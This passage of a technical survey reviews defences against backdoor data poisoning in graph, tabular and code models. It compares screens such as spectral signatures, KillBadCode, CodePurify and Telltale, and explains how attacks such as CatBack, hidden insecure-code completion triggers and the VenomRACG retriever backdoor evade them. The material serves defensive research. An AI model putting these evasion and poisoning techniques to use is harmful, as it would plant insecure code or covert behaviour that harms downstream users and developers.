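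The owner of a trained model can also try to repair it with trusted data, though ordinary fine-tuning may need a lot of it. In *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on clean data equal to 20% of a protein dataset, and one type of network still had an attack success rate of 63%. Their method, GraphNAD, trains the backdoored network to match the internal patterns of a fine-tuned copy, and brought the rate below 5% with 3% clean data. GCleaner, from *No Matter What You Do* by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), reconstructs a likely trigger, then trains the network to ignore it. It cut the attack success rate to about 10% with 1% clean data.

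Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how PRAETORIAN works. One used a single trigger node per victim and chose victims that already had the target label, which weakens both scores. With ten victims on Cora, PRAETORIAN found only 28% of them and cut the attack success rate from 54% to 18%. With 160 victims, it found about 90% and the rate fell to zero. Another attacker added random noise to larger triggers and poisoned more victims. Some of these attacks still succeeded at least 80% of the time, but they required many extra nodes, which an owner might notice.

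Results for the same defence can vary greatly between research teams. Pan, Chen and colleagues found that RIGBD kept the success rates of the GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attacks below 15% on all four graphs they used. Yang and colleagues tested RIGBD on the same graphs and measured an average attack success rate of 55% across those three attacks and an older one. Yang and colleagues poisoned only 10 victims on Cora, whereas Pan, Chen and colleagues poisoned 40, which may explain part of the difference on that graph. But both teams poisoned 565 victims on OGB-arxiv with DPGBA, and Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 61% against RIGBD while Pan, Chen and colleagues measured 0.02%.

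## Tables and spreadsheets

Tables avoid some of the difficulties of recordings, time series and graphs. Each row is a natural unit to screen and usually has a label, and rows rarely overlap or influence one another. The problems come from the columns and from the kinds of model people train on tabular data.

### Columns, categories and trees

Every pixel in a photograph uses the same scale, but a table of loan applications might list age in years next to income in pounds. If incomes differ by tens of thousands and ages by tens, nearly all the variance is in the income column. Spectral signatures applied to the raw table would flag the applicants with the most extreme incomes. Dividing each column by its standard deviation fixes this, but it gives a useless column as much weight as an important one.

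Categorical values are hard to blend because they are mutually exclusive. The usual encoding turns marital status into several columns of zeros and ones, with exactly one 1 in each row. STRIP, which blends inputs, would produce an applicant with 0.5 for married and 0.5 for single. The defender can swap whole cells between rows instead, but this may create implausible combinations, such as a retired 19-year-old, and nobody knows how a clean model should react to them.

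The order of a table's columns has no meaning, so a trigger is defined by its columns and their values, not by a position or shape. Some of those columns may also legitimately determine the label. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) found that raising a plot's elevation was enough to make a clean forest-type classifier consistently predict one type. Neural Cleanse, which searches for small changes that send inputs to one class, could easily misidentify elevation as a trigger.

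Many of the best models for tables are collections of decision trees. A decision tree sorts rows with questions such as "Is income above 30,000?". Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. These models have no hidden layers, so they produce no activations for spectral signatures and activation clustering to analyse.

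### Ordinary values in a rare combination

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past loans. Retired people took out 2,000 of them and people aged 25 to 34 took out 2,500, but only four applicants were both. An attacker adds 50 rows for retired people aged 25 to 34 and labels them all "repaid".

Checking each column separately doesn't reveal the attack. The share of retired applicants rises only from 20% to 20.4% and the share aged 25 to 34 from 25% to 25.4%, and every poisoned row has a common value in both columns. Checking pairs of columns works better because few applicants are both retired and aged 25 to 34. If age and employment were unrelated, about 520 of the 10,050 rows would have this combination, but only 54 do, which makes it about ten times rarer than expected. Before the attack it was 125 times rarer, so each row the attacker adds makes the combination less unusual.

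Checking every pair of columns quickly becomes impractical. A table with 50 columns has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. If the check on each pair flags 0.1% of clean rows, and the checks are independent, about 71% of clean rows will fail at least one. Using a trained network may avoid this problem, because it mostly learns combinations that help predict the label, and a working trigger has to be one of them.

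### Spectral signatures on TabNet

Pleiter and colleagues attacked three neural networks designed for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) on four large datasets: CovType (forest types, seven classes), HIGGS (particle collisions, two classes), LOAN (loan records, two classes) and SDSS (objects in the sky, three classes).

The simplest trigger tested by Pleiter and colleagues sets one column to a value above its normal maximum, by 10% of the column's range. A range check would catch it. For TabNet on CovType, 37 mislabelled rows out of roughly 370,000 were enough for a successful attack with this trigger. Another trigger uses only normal values by setting each of the three most important columns to its most common value. Pleiter and colleagues confirmed that no clean row had all three values, so the trigger is a rare combination like the one in the bank's table. It needed poisoning rates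 of up to 3%, but then worked nearly every time in most tests.

They looked for the poisoned rows by applying spectral signatures to the 64 values that enter TabNet's last layer and drawing histograms of the scores. In most cases the poisoned rows formed a clearly separate group. With the in-range trigger, the separation was weaker on CovType, and poisoned and clean rows overlapped on HIGGS.

The HIGGS failure occurred because even a clean model assigned most rows with those three values to the target class. The backdoored network could therefore process the poisoned rows much like genuine members of that class, with little separate response for a screen to detect. For the same reason, removing every poisoned row would not have stopped the trigger from working on most inputs.

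An attacker can produce this overlap deliberately. In an adaptive test, Pleiter and colleagues chose the values most common among rows of the target class, rather than in the whole table, and spectral signatures mostly failed to separate the poisoned rows. On CovType the poisoned rows were still distinguishable, but class 3, which contained no poison, had a similar histogram. A defender who did not know the target class could easily have discarded rows from class 3 instead.

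All these results are judgements from histograms. Pleiter and colleagues give no detection rates for the screen and did not retrain a model on the data that would have remained after screening.

### CatBack

Three of the same researchers later built an attack that spectral signatures mostly fail to stop (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025, *CatBack*). They convert each category to a number based on how common it is, so they can change categories by small amounts, as they can with incomes. They compute one set of small changes covering every column and add it to each row they poison. The changes are designed to make a clean model assign the rows to the target class while keeping values close to the most common ones.

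In the main test of spectral signatures, 2% of the table was poisoned and the defender knew the true poisoning rate. The method still failed in more than 75% of cases (apparently combinations of dataset and model). It did detect most of the poisoned rows in the smallest table, which has 11,162 rows of bank marketing data.

Their results for Beatrix are weaker evidence than they look. For each class, Beatrix measures how far the correlations among a network's activations depart from normal, then compares the class with the median of all classes. It reports a backdoor if the logarithm of the final score exceeds 2. On the four tables with two classes, the logarithm was −0.39 in 11 of 12 tests. This result is almost guaranteed with two classes, because both lie equally far from their median. Dividing that distance by the median distance, with the usual scaling factor of 1.4826, always gives 0.6745,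 whose logarithm is −0.39, so even the crudest attack would have gone undetected. Only CovType, which has seven classes, really tests Beatrix, and the highest of its three values was 0.11.

Tajalli and colleagues also tried Isolation Forest, a general outlier detector that splits the table at random and flags rows that take few splits to separate from the rest. On a census table with 520 poisoned rows, it flagged 520 rows, all of them clean. On CovType it found none of the 9,296 poisoned rows. Random selection would have found about 10 poisoned rows in the census table and 186 in CovType. CatBack's rows therefore look more ordinary than clean rows, and a screen that flagged unusually typical rows might do better. DBSCAN, which flags rows outside dense regions, flagged 18% of the poisoned rows in the census table but also 56% of the clean ones.

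The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pleiter and colleagues' basic triggers put the same values in the same few columns of every poisoned row, which tends to shift all the representations in one direction. CatBack's poisoned rows differ from one another, and the attack pushes them towards the target class, as happened by accident on HIGGS. The earlier test also relied on histograms from TabNet, while the later one removed a fixed number of rows and used several networks. Pleiter and colleagues' adaptive attack had already pointed towards the later result.

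CatBack's success rates are mostly above 90% at a 1% poisoning rate. Some of that success may not come from the poisoning, because the attacker computes the changes to fool a clean model. The same may be true of some forecasting and graph triggers.

### Screening for models without a hidden layer

One way to screen data for a tree model is to train a neural network on the same data, screen its activations, and train the trees on the remaining rows. This assumes that the network and the trees learn the same poison. CatBack gives some support for this assumption. Tajalli and colleagues used TabNet to compute the attack's changes, then used those changes to poison the data for XGBoost. The backdoor worked on at least 93% of triggered rows at a 1% poisoning rate.

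The assumption is less safe for other kinds of poison. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, added one mislabelled copy of a row to a model's training data and then asked the model to classify the original. Averaged over 30 tables, this reversed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions, 52% of CatBoost's and 1.8% of a logistic regression's. If the screening network resists the poison as well as logistic regression did, its activations may show no trace of the poison, even though it will mislead the trees. None of these studies tested the whole procedure, from screening with a network to retraining the trees.

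Malware researchers have instead screened the columns directly. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), Severi, Meyer and colleagues used EMBER, a table that describes 600,000 Windows programs in 2,351 columns. They altered 6,000 harmless programs and left the labels correct. This appears to be the malware experiment that NIST cites as a case where image screens failed. It was a harsh test of spectral signatures, because the team computed them from the 32 most important columns instead of a network's activations.

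The table shows their results for LightGBM. One trigger uses the rarest values of important columns. The other, a blended trigger, uses a combination of values found in many real harmless programs.

| Screen | Rare values: poison found | Harmless programs removed | Blended trigger: poison found | Harmless programs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 16% | 45,000 | 5% | 45,000 |
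| Density clustering (HDBSCAN) | 64% | 102,251 | 27% | 115,282 |
| Isolation Forest | 100% | 11,184 | 3% | 8,927 |

Spectral signatures removed 16% of the poison and 15% of the harmless programs, which is about what random removal would achieve. Isolation Forest found every program with rare values, but only about 1% of them when it used all 2,351 columns. The blended trigger defeated all three screens. Looking for rare combinations would not have helped, because hundreds or thousands of real programs can share the trigger's combination of values. However, the blended trigger made a weaker backdoor, disguising 17% of malware before any screening, compared with 41% for the rare values.

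### A screen that needs only columns and a loss

Two members of that team later helped to develop a screen that works with trees. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, assume that the attacker can alter only harmless samples and cannot change labels. Their method has five steps:

1. Fit a decision tree to the data and keep the most useful columns. They kept 4 of about 1,100 for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for malware.
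2. Group the harmless rows by their values in those columns, using a clustering method that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Assume the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the malicious rows.
4. Compute the model's average loss on each remaining cluster. Add the clusters with the lowest loss, 5% of all clusters at a time, and retrain after each addition.
5. Stop once 80% of the clusters are in the training set, and discard the others.

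A high loss is suspicious here because the model starts from data that should contain no poison, so it has not learned to connect the trigger with the harmless label. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) instead treats a low loss as suspicious.

On botnet traffic, with a gradient boosting model, the screen cut attack success rates from 51–88% to 0–6.5%. On EMBER, with LightGBM, it cut them from 25–99% to 6–21%. A variant also measures how much each cluster's loss drops when the cluster is added to the training set. It kept the EMBER rates at about 7% or less, and below 2% for the blended trigger that had defeated the earlier screens.

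Severi and colleagues also tried keeping the suspicious rows but replacing the values in their important columns with values from clean rows. This preserved more accuracy on ordinary data but did not stop the attack on EMBER. At a 2% poisoning rate, 68% of triggered malware was classified as harmless, compared with 59% without any defence.

The basic version discards a fifth of the clusters even if nobody has poisoned the table, and some of those clusters may contain rare but genuine behaviour. It also depends on the attacker using important columns. An attacker who mixed in unimportant ones could scatter the poisoned rows across clusters. Severi and colleagues expect this to weaken the attack too, but did not test it.

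### Missing values as a trigger

A trigger can consist only of empty cells. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, used hospital records to predict which intensive-care patients would die. Each record covers 17 measurements over 48 hours, or 816 cells. On average, 57% of the cells in such records are empty. Before training, a program fills each gap with the patient's last known value or a default. It also adds a mask, a second grid that marks which cells hold real measurements.

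The trigger is one particular mask, or pattern of missing values. Joe and colleagues generated it with a network trained on real masks, so its gaps look natural. When they poisoned and relabelled 0.4% of the training records, the backdoor worked 98% of the time on a linear model. An earlier attack that altered the measurements needed to poison 3% of the records.

Joe and colleagues did not test any screen. A screen based only on the filled-in values would miss much of the evidence, so a defender should include the mask as extra columns. Counting identical masks might be enough against this version of the attack, because the poisoned records share one pattern of 816 cells that should rarely repeat by chance. An attacker could respond by varying a few cells from record to record. Training without the mask makes the attack much harder but discards information that improves the model's predictions.

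### Tables that a model reads at prediction time

Some newer models, such as the tabular foundation models TabPFN and TabICL, do not train on the user's table. They are pretrained to predict from tables in general, and for each prediction they read a set of labelled rows, called the context. The rows to screen for poisoning are those in the context, and the screening cannot use training losses because the model never trains on these rows.

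Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, put a trigger in 10 of 2,000 context rows describing network traffic. TabPFN then classified 96% of triggered attacks as harmless, and TabICL did the same for 99.7%. The trigger set columns to ten standard deviations above their average, so a range check should expose it.

A single mislabelled row is harder to find, because most image screens look for a group of similar poisoned samples. In Alparslan's attack, a mislabelled copy of the row being classified reversed 65% of TabPFN's correct predictions and 53% of TabICL's, although the copy made up as little as one row in 2,400. The defender does know which row the model is about to classify, so Alparslan suggests checking the context for duplicates of it before each prediction, though a slightly altered copy might pass.

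TabPFN's prediction is a weighted vote of the context rows, so the weights also offer a more general clue to poisoning. When a single copy reversed a prediction, it had the largest weight 83% of the time on average. For important decisions, someone could check the label of the row with the most weight.

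## Program code

A function in a program can be three lines long or three hundred, whereas every row of a spreadsheet has the same columns. Programmers can also rewrite a function without changing its results, for example by renaming variables or adding statements that never run. An attacker can use any such change as a trigger, and the poisoned code will pass the same tests as the original.

Experiments on code mostly use three kinds of trigger: fixed, grammatical and adaptive. The first two are the kinds of dead code used in the 2020 LSTM study. A fixed trigger is one line repeated in every poisoned function, while a grammatical trigger is a version generated for each function from a small grammar. An adaptive trigger renames variables, with the new names computed to suit each function. Honest programmers also leave unused statements and odd names in their code, so these triggers can look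 ordinary. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*, cite a test in which people recognised only 4.45% of the samples with adaptive triggers.

A network may represent a long function full of loops very differently from a short one, and that difference can be much larger than the effect of a trigger. If the model labels code, as a bug detector does, a screen can at least compare functions within the same class. Models that write summaries, repairs or completions have no classes, so a screen usually compares each function with all the others.

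### Tuning spectral signatures

Le and colleagues suspected that spectral signatures had done badly on code partly because researchers kept reusing old settings. They poisoned a collection of Python functions and summaries using three triggers at three poisoning rates, giving every poisoned function the summary "This function is load from the disk safely". Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded 100% of the time. They then ran spectral signatures with 1 to 50 singular vectors, using representations from either CodeBERT or CodeT5 (two transformers pretrained on code) and removing 10% or 15% of the pool. This gave 28 versions of the defence, or 252 settings across the nine attacks.

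The usual settings are ten singular vectors and removal of 1.5 times as many samples as the attacker poisoned, both taken from the 2020 LSTM study. The table gives attack success rates after retraining, with the best version chosen separately for each attack.

| Trigger | 1% poison: usual | Best | 5% poison: usual | Best | 10% poison: usual | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% | 0% | 98.25% | 28.07% | 100% | 42.11% |
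| Grammatical | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.29% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

Better settings helped most against the grammatical trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, cutting the attack success rate from 100% to 4.29%. At a 10% poisoning rate, the same trigger still worked 99% of the time against even the best version of the defence.

Le and colleagues identified the best results in hindsight, by retraining a model for every version and measuring the attack, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do. Some of the improvement at a 5% rate may also come from removing more data, since 1.5 times 5% is only 7.5% of the pool. The success rates also somewhat overstate how well the screen works, because an attack counts as stopped if the screen flags the triggered test input, even if the retrained model would have given the attacker's output. A data curator,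 who controls only the pool, may do worse.

CodeBERT's representations worked better against the fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5's worked better against the adaptive one. Function length seemed to matter with both models, but in opposite directions. In a sample of functions with adaptive triggers at a 5% rate, the ones the screen missed with CodeBERT averaged 164 tokens (the pieces into which a model splits code), compared with 126 for those it caught. With CodeT5, the missed functions were shorter, averaging 44 tokens compared with 59.

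### Many singular vectors or few

The best number of singular vectors depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, versions with 15 or more usually stopped the attack completely, while most versions with fewer than 10 left its success rate at 100%. At 5%, three vectors worked fairly well, with average attack success rates of 39% for CodeT5 and 58% for CodeBERT. At 10%, two vectors did best, but attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on average.

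Le and colleagues report this pattern without explaining it. The variance formula from the two-dimensional example explains much of it, because poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along its own direction. Suppose the poisoned functions lie 14 units from the clean ones, along a direction in which clean functions have a variance of 1, and the clean data's variances along its other leading directions are 30, 15, 10, 7.5 and so on (30 divided by the direction's rank).

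At a 10% poisoning rate, the variance along the poison's direction is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 196, or about 18.6, which ranks second. At 5% it is about 10.3 and ranks third. At 1% it is about 2.9 and ranks eleventh, so a screen that uses the top ten directions just misses it.

Extra directions also add noise from ordinary differences between functions. The screen can tolerate this noise when only 1% of the pool is poisoned, because removing 10% to 15% of the pool removes 10 to 15 times as many functions as the attacker poisoned. When 10% is poisoned, a screen that removes 10% of the pool has no such margin, so every clean function it removes leaves a poisoned one behind.

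To choose the number of vectors, a defender needs a rough idea of the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues suggest checking the model's test score. If the test functions come from the same poisoned source as the training data, the model will predict the attacker's fixed summary perfectly, which inflates its score. With grammatical triggers, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference summaries, rose from 17.5 to about 25.6 at a 10% poisoning rate but only to 18.0 at 1%. A defender who sees a score far above published results can therefore suspect a high poisoning rate. This method only works if the attacker always wants the model to produce the same text.

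### Why the detection rate can mislead

Measuring the attack success rate requires retraining a model for every version of the screen, so researchers often compare detection rates instead. Le and colleagues found that the purity of the remaining data, meaning the share of it that is clean, was a better guide. If ε is the poisoning rate, r the detection rate and q the share of the pool removed,

purity = 1 − ε(1 − r) / (1 − q).

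Suppose a screen removes 15% of the pool and catches 90% of the poison. At a 1% poisoning rate, about 0.12% of the remaining data is poisoned. At a 10% poisoning rate, the same detection rate leaves 1.2%, which is more than the 1% at which every undefended attack succeeded.

Across all 252 settings, the success of the defence had a rank correlation of 0.761 with purity, 0.311 with the detection rate and 0.169 with the false positive rate, which Le and colleagues define as the share of flagged samples that are clean. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

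The correlations at a 5% poisoning rate are puzzling. If the poisoning rate is fixed and the screen removes either 10% or 15% of the pool, the formula makes purity rise almost in step with the detection rate, so both should predict the outcome about equally well. They do at a 1% rate, with correlations of 0.871 for purity and 0.863 for the detection rate, but at 5% the correlations are 0.569 and −0.045. Le and colleagues may have computed the two measures on different data.

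The purity of the filtered data is also a poor guide to which trigger is more dangerous. When 5% of the pool was poisoned and the defence removed 15% of the pool, the best settings left 0.17% poison with the fixed trigger and 0.33% with the adaptive one. Yet the fixed trigger still worked 28% of the time and the adaptive one never did, probably because a model needs fewer examples to learn a line of code that never changes.

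### Insecure code without a trigger

An attacker who wants a model to write insecure code may not need a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* tests an attack in which each poisoned sample keeps its ordinary task description, but the attacker replaces the code with an insecure version that does the same job. The model then tends to write insecure code when someone asks for something similar.

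The study used about 1,200 Python samples and three transformers, and compared detection methods by their F1 scores. At a 20% poisoning rate, the best F1 was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, while flagging every sample would have scored 0.33. With CodeBERT, spectral signatures flagged about a tenth of the pool but found only 2% of the poisoned samples, much worse than random selection. On unpoisoned data, different versions of activation clustering flagged from 1% to 61% of the samples.

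Static analysis did better. A static analyser checks code for known mistakes without running it, so it needs no trained model. Semgrep, the analyser in this study, found 35 of 60 poisoned samples at a 5% poisoning rate and flagged 80 clean ones, for an F1 of 0.40. At 20%, it found 149 of 240 and flagged 38 clean ones, for an F1 of 0.70. Its detection rate barely changed, from 58% to 62%, so the F1 rose mainly because poison made up more of the pool.

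### Hidden insecure code and near-duplicates

Semgrep can find poison only if the insecure code is visible. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* describes attacks on code completion that hide this code. The trigger is text that already appears in the victims' files, such as a licence notice. In each poisoned sample, the attacker changes one word of the notice and one word of the insecure line, always following the same rule. The model learns the rule and applies it to the real notice to produce an insecure line that never appeared in the training data. Semgrep did not detect the hidden insecure line in any of the poisoned samples. When the attacker left the line visible, Semgrep flagged between 40% and nearly all of the samples, depending on the type of flaw.

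Spectral signatures seemed to work much better. For every attack but one, removing 2% of the training data caught more than half the poison, and removing about 3% caught 80%. The exception was an attack in which numbers in a comment specify which earlier words the model should combine. To catch 80% of that poison, the defender had to remove at least 60% of the data.

However, the screen was mostly detecting copies. Most of the attacks used many near-identical versions of each of 40 files. Unaltered copies of those files scored about as high as the poisoned ones, while some clean files that contained the licence notice scored very low. When the researchers built poison with almost no near-duplicates, removing 2% of the data caught about 1.6% of the poison, slightly worse than chance. Catching 80% of the poison required removing 86% of the data.

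The researchers repeated six attacks without near-duplicates, and four of the attacks still produced insecure code 46% to 64% of the time. A defender should therefore remove near-duplicates before screening but not assume that the remaining data is safe. The researchers screened only an average of the last hidden layer, so another representation might do better.

### How natural the code looks

KillBadCode, from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, examines the text of the code instead of a network's representations. People write code in repetitive ways, so even a simple statistical model can often guess what comes next. A trigger tends to interrupt these familiar patterns. The screen works as follows:

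1. Train a 4-gram model on about 2,000 clean snippets. This model predicts each token from the three before it.
2. For each snippet s in the pool, compute the cross-entropy e(s), which is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each one.
3. Delete one token at a time and recompute the cross-entropy. If it falls, the snippet has become more natural, so record the drop.
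4. Add up the drops for each distinct token t across the whole pool: S(t) = Σ max(0, e(s) − e(s without t)).
5. Take the ten tokens with the highest totals and remove every sample that contains any of them.

Adding up the drops across the pool makes the screen much more reliable. In one snippet, deleting the harmless token "hex" caused a larger drop than deleting the trigger "rb", but "rb" had a far higher total across all the snippets. ONION, a defence for ordinary text that checks each sample separately, wrongly flagged an average of 63% to 80% of clean samples, depending on the task.

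Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on four tasks: finding defects, recognising functions that do the same thing, searching for code and repairing code. They poisoned 1% of each dataset with five kinds of trigger, and KillBadCode found all the poison in all 20 tests. On the same data, spectral signatures found between 1% and 26% of the poison on average, depending on the task, and activation clustering found between 17% and 55%.

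Sun and colleagues report an average false positive rate of 8.3% for KillBadCode, although their 20 individual results average about 6.8%. The rates range from 0.5% to 23.4% and are highest when the trigger renames a variable. If 1% of the samples are poisoned, a false positive rate of 8.3% means discarding about eight clean samples for every poisoned one. They also report precision (the share of removed samples that are poisoned) averaging about 90% or more for three of the tasks, but these figures would be correct only if about half the pool were poisoned.

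After the models were retrained on the remaining data, attacks succeeded about 4% of the time on function matching and repair. They succeeded 34% of the time on defect detection, but a model trained on clean data made the same mistake 31% of the time.

A more capable language model made the screen worse. CodeLlama, a large model for code, also caught all the poison from one attack but flagged 93% of the clean samples. Sun and colleagues think such a model can interpret a strange token from the rest of the snippet, so deleting the token changes little. The 4-gram model uses only the previous three tokens, and anything unfamiliar affects it strongly.

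How the screen splits code into tokens matters even more. With CodeLlama's tokeniser, KillBadCode caught all the poison in the defect data. With CodeBERT's, it caught 8% on average, probably because that tokeniser makes larger tokens and can merge a short trigger with the name around it. A defender should check the choice of tokeniser first.

KillBadCode also caught about 95% of the poison when attackers chose triggers that a language model scored as more natural. An attacker could use a very common token such as "get", which appears in 61% of the Python functions, but the backdoor then works poorly because the token also appears with many correct outputs. KillBadCode does not examine comments, so it would miss a trigger in a licence notice. It always picks ten tokens, so it removes some data even from a clean pool.

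### Hiding one piece at a time

*CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests which parts of a function a backdoored model depends on. It hides one variable name or statement at a time and records how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. In one poisoned function, hiding the dead code changed the confidence by 0.68 and reversed the answer, while hiding any other statement made almost no difference. In a clean function, many parts tend to affect the confidence a little.

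CodePurify measures this contrast with entropy, which is lower when one part dominates:

P_i = exp(I_i) / Σ_j exp(I_j), and H = −Σ P_i log P_i.

If H is below a threshold, CodePurify treats the part with the largest I as the trigger and uses another model to generate a harmless replacement.

Mu and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.1 when no clean samples are available, but the formula as written cannot give an entropy that low. I is at most 1, so a function with ten parts has an entropy between about 2.18 and 2.30, and one with two parts has an entropy of at least 0.58. Entropy also rises with the number of parts, so a single threshold would flag short functions just for being short. A defender should set the threshold using clean functions of similar length, or first divide H by the logarithm of the number of parts.

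Mu and colleagues tested four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. The table gives average attack success rates with each defence. Without a defence, the averages were at least 99%.

| Task | Model | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | CodePurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 65.5% | 69.4% | 44.2% |
| Defect detection | CodeT5 | 69.4% | 84.6% | 4.3% |
| Function matching | CodeBERT | 100% | 91.0% | 18.0% |
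| Function matching | CodeT5 | 100% | 80.7% | 16.9% |
| Program repair | CodeBERT | 74.9% | 14.6% | 2.4% |
| Program repair | CodeT5 | 73.0% | 14.7% | 2.6% |

CodePurify had the lowest average in every row and reduced ordinary performance by less than 1.5 points. But it repaired inputs at run time and left the backdoor in the model, whereas the other two methods screened the training data before a new model was trained. Mu and colleagues suggest screening a pool with the entropy test but leave that experiment to future work. As with STEP on speech, memorised training samples could make the results worse.

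On program repair, activation clustering reduced the attack success rate to about 15% on average, but its results varied widely. It cut most attacks to below 2%, but failed almost completely against the grammatical trigger at a 1% poisoning rate, which still worked at least 97% of the time.

### Twenty samples in 454,451

Backdoor attacks can also work at much lower poisoning rates. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, put 20 poisoned functions into collections of Java code of different sizes. With 100,000 to 300,000 functions, a fixed trigger worked more than 70% of the time on CodeT5. In the full training set of 454,451 functions (a poisoning rate of 0.004%), the best attack worked 14% of the time and most of the others less than 3%. Half the repositories in the collection contribute at least 20 functions, so an attacker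 could need to poison only one repository.

Spectral signatures removed none of the poisoned samples, which is unsurprising because 20 functions add almost nothing to the variance of a pool that large. In the worked example with Δ = 14, they would add less than 0.01. KillBadCode might also perform poorly, because it adds up evidence across the pool, and a trigger that appears only 20 times could easily rank below common tokens. Sun and colleagues tested it only at poisoning rates of 1% or more.

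The number of poisoned samples matters as well as their share. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the attacks on CodeT5 failed completely in a collection of 10,000 functions with one poisoned sample, but worked in a collection of 200,000 with 20 poisoned samples. The number of samples used for each model update also makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues normally updated the model after every sample. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the average attack success rate was over 80% with these updates but under 5% when each update used 32 samples, although one of the three models also became much worse at its ordinary task.

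### Poisoned code search

Some coding assistants use a search model, called a retriever, to pick relevant snippets from a collection, which a language model then uses to write the answer. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe VenomRACG, an attack on these assistants, in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. The attacker trains a retriever to favour code containing a certain trigger whenever a request includes a common word such as "file", then publishes the retriever for others to download. The attacker also gets a few insecure snippets with the trigger into the collection.

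When these snippets made up less than 0.05% of the collection, the retriever ranked one of them among its top five results for 51% of the targeted requests. GPT-4o then wrote insecure code in over 40% of the targeted cases.

KillBadCode caught all the poison from an earlier attack on code search. That attack's triggers were rare in ordinary code, so they looked unnatural in the insecure snippets too. VenomRACG instead uses words that are rare in ordinary code but common in insecure code, and inserts them where they fit the surrounding syntax and meaning. Li, Lin and colleagues report that KillBadCode, spectral signatures and activation clustering all detect little of this poison. A developer who downloads the trained retriever also has no access to its training data and can screen only the collection of snippets.

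## Screens built to work on any data type

The screen that did best on graphs relied on links between similar nodes, the one for time series on a daily cycle, and the one for program code on programmers' habits. A data curator who handles all three would rather run one screen on everything, and training loss is the natural basis for it. Recording each sample's loss after each pass through the data gives a list of numbers for any data type, and nobody has to sort the samples into classes or choose a hidden layer.

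The main attempt to build such a screen is Telltale, which Gao and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025. It doesn't need trusted data or an estimate of the poisoning rate.

### How Telltale works

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) assumes that the network learns poison quickly. Gao and colleagues found that this depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the loss on poisoned images stayed below the loss on clean ones when the trigger worked on any image. When the backdoor responded to only one class, the two overlapped and the poisoned loss was often higher. With Narcissus, the optimised clean-label attack, it was always higher. Telltale therefore ignores which loss is lower and looks for a group of samples whose loss curves have an unusual shape:

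1. Train a network on the pool in the ordinary way and record every sample's loss after every pass.
2. Watch the loss on validation data. Once it levels off, continue for a set number of passes and keep only the losses from this last stretch.
3. Compress each list with an LSTM encoder, which learns to shorten the lists in such a way that a second LSTM can reconstruct them.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its size) and a phase (its timing).
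5. Group the results with DBSCAN, which joins samples that lie close together and leaves isolated ones out of every group.

Gao and colleagues don't say which groups the screen removes, but presumably it removes everything outside the largest one. They chose DBSCAN because it can return a single group when the pool contains no poison. K-means, set to find two groups, caught 97% of the poison in one test but flagged 51% of a clean pool.

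The Fourier transform can make a poisoned sample easier to distinguish from clean ones. Suppose the loss on one clean sample is 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 over four passes, the loss on another is 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the loss on a poisoned sample stays at 0.01. Compared as plain lists, the two clean samples are 0.40 apart and the poisoned one is 0.43 from each of them, so distance barely separates it. After the transform, both clean samples have amplitudes of 0.8, 0, 0.4 and 0, while the poisoned sample has amplitudes of 0.04, 0, 0 and 0. The clean samples are now identical, and the poisoned one is 0.86 away from them.

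The gain comes from splitting the waves into amplitude and phase. The transform alone multiplies all distances by the same factor, which cannot help a clustering method. In tests on CIFAR-10, amplitudes alone separated most of the poison, and adding the phases separated nearly all of it. The example is only a rough guide to Telltale because Telltale runs the encoder first, and the encoder's outputs are no longer losses from successive passes.

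Removing or changing any of these parts made the method less accurate. With a simple patch as the trigger, the full method caught 99.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. Those rates changed to 85% and 35% without the encoder, and to 83% and 40% without the transform. Using the losses from every pass, instead of only the last ones, lowered the detection rate to 90% for the patch and from 96% to 84% for Narcissus.

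The radius within which DBSCAN counts two samples as neighbours may also not suit new kinds of data. Gao and colleagues set it to 5, but squared errors in a traffic forecast can be thousands of times larger than a classification loss, so a defender would have to rescale the losses or choose a new radius.

### Sound, text and ages

The table gives the tests that went beyond image classification. "Passes kept" is the stretch of training that Telltale used.

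| Task | Network | Poisoned samples | Passes kept | Poison found | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech commands | Two-layer convolutional | About 192 (3%) | 104–150 | 97.32% | 0.13% |
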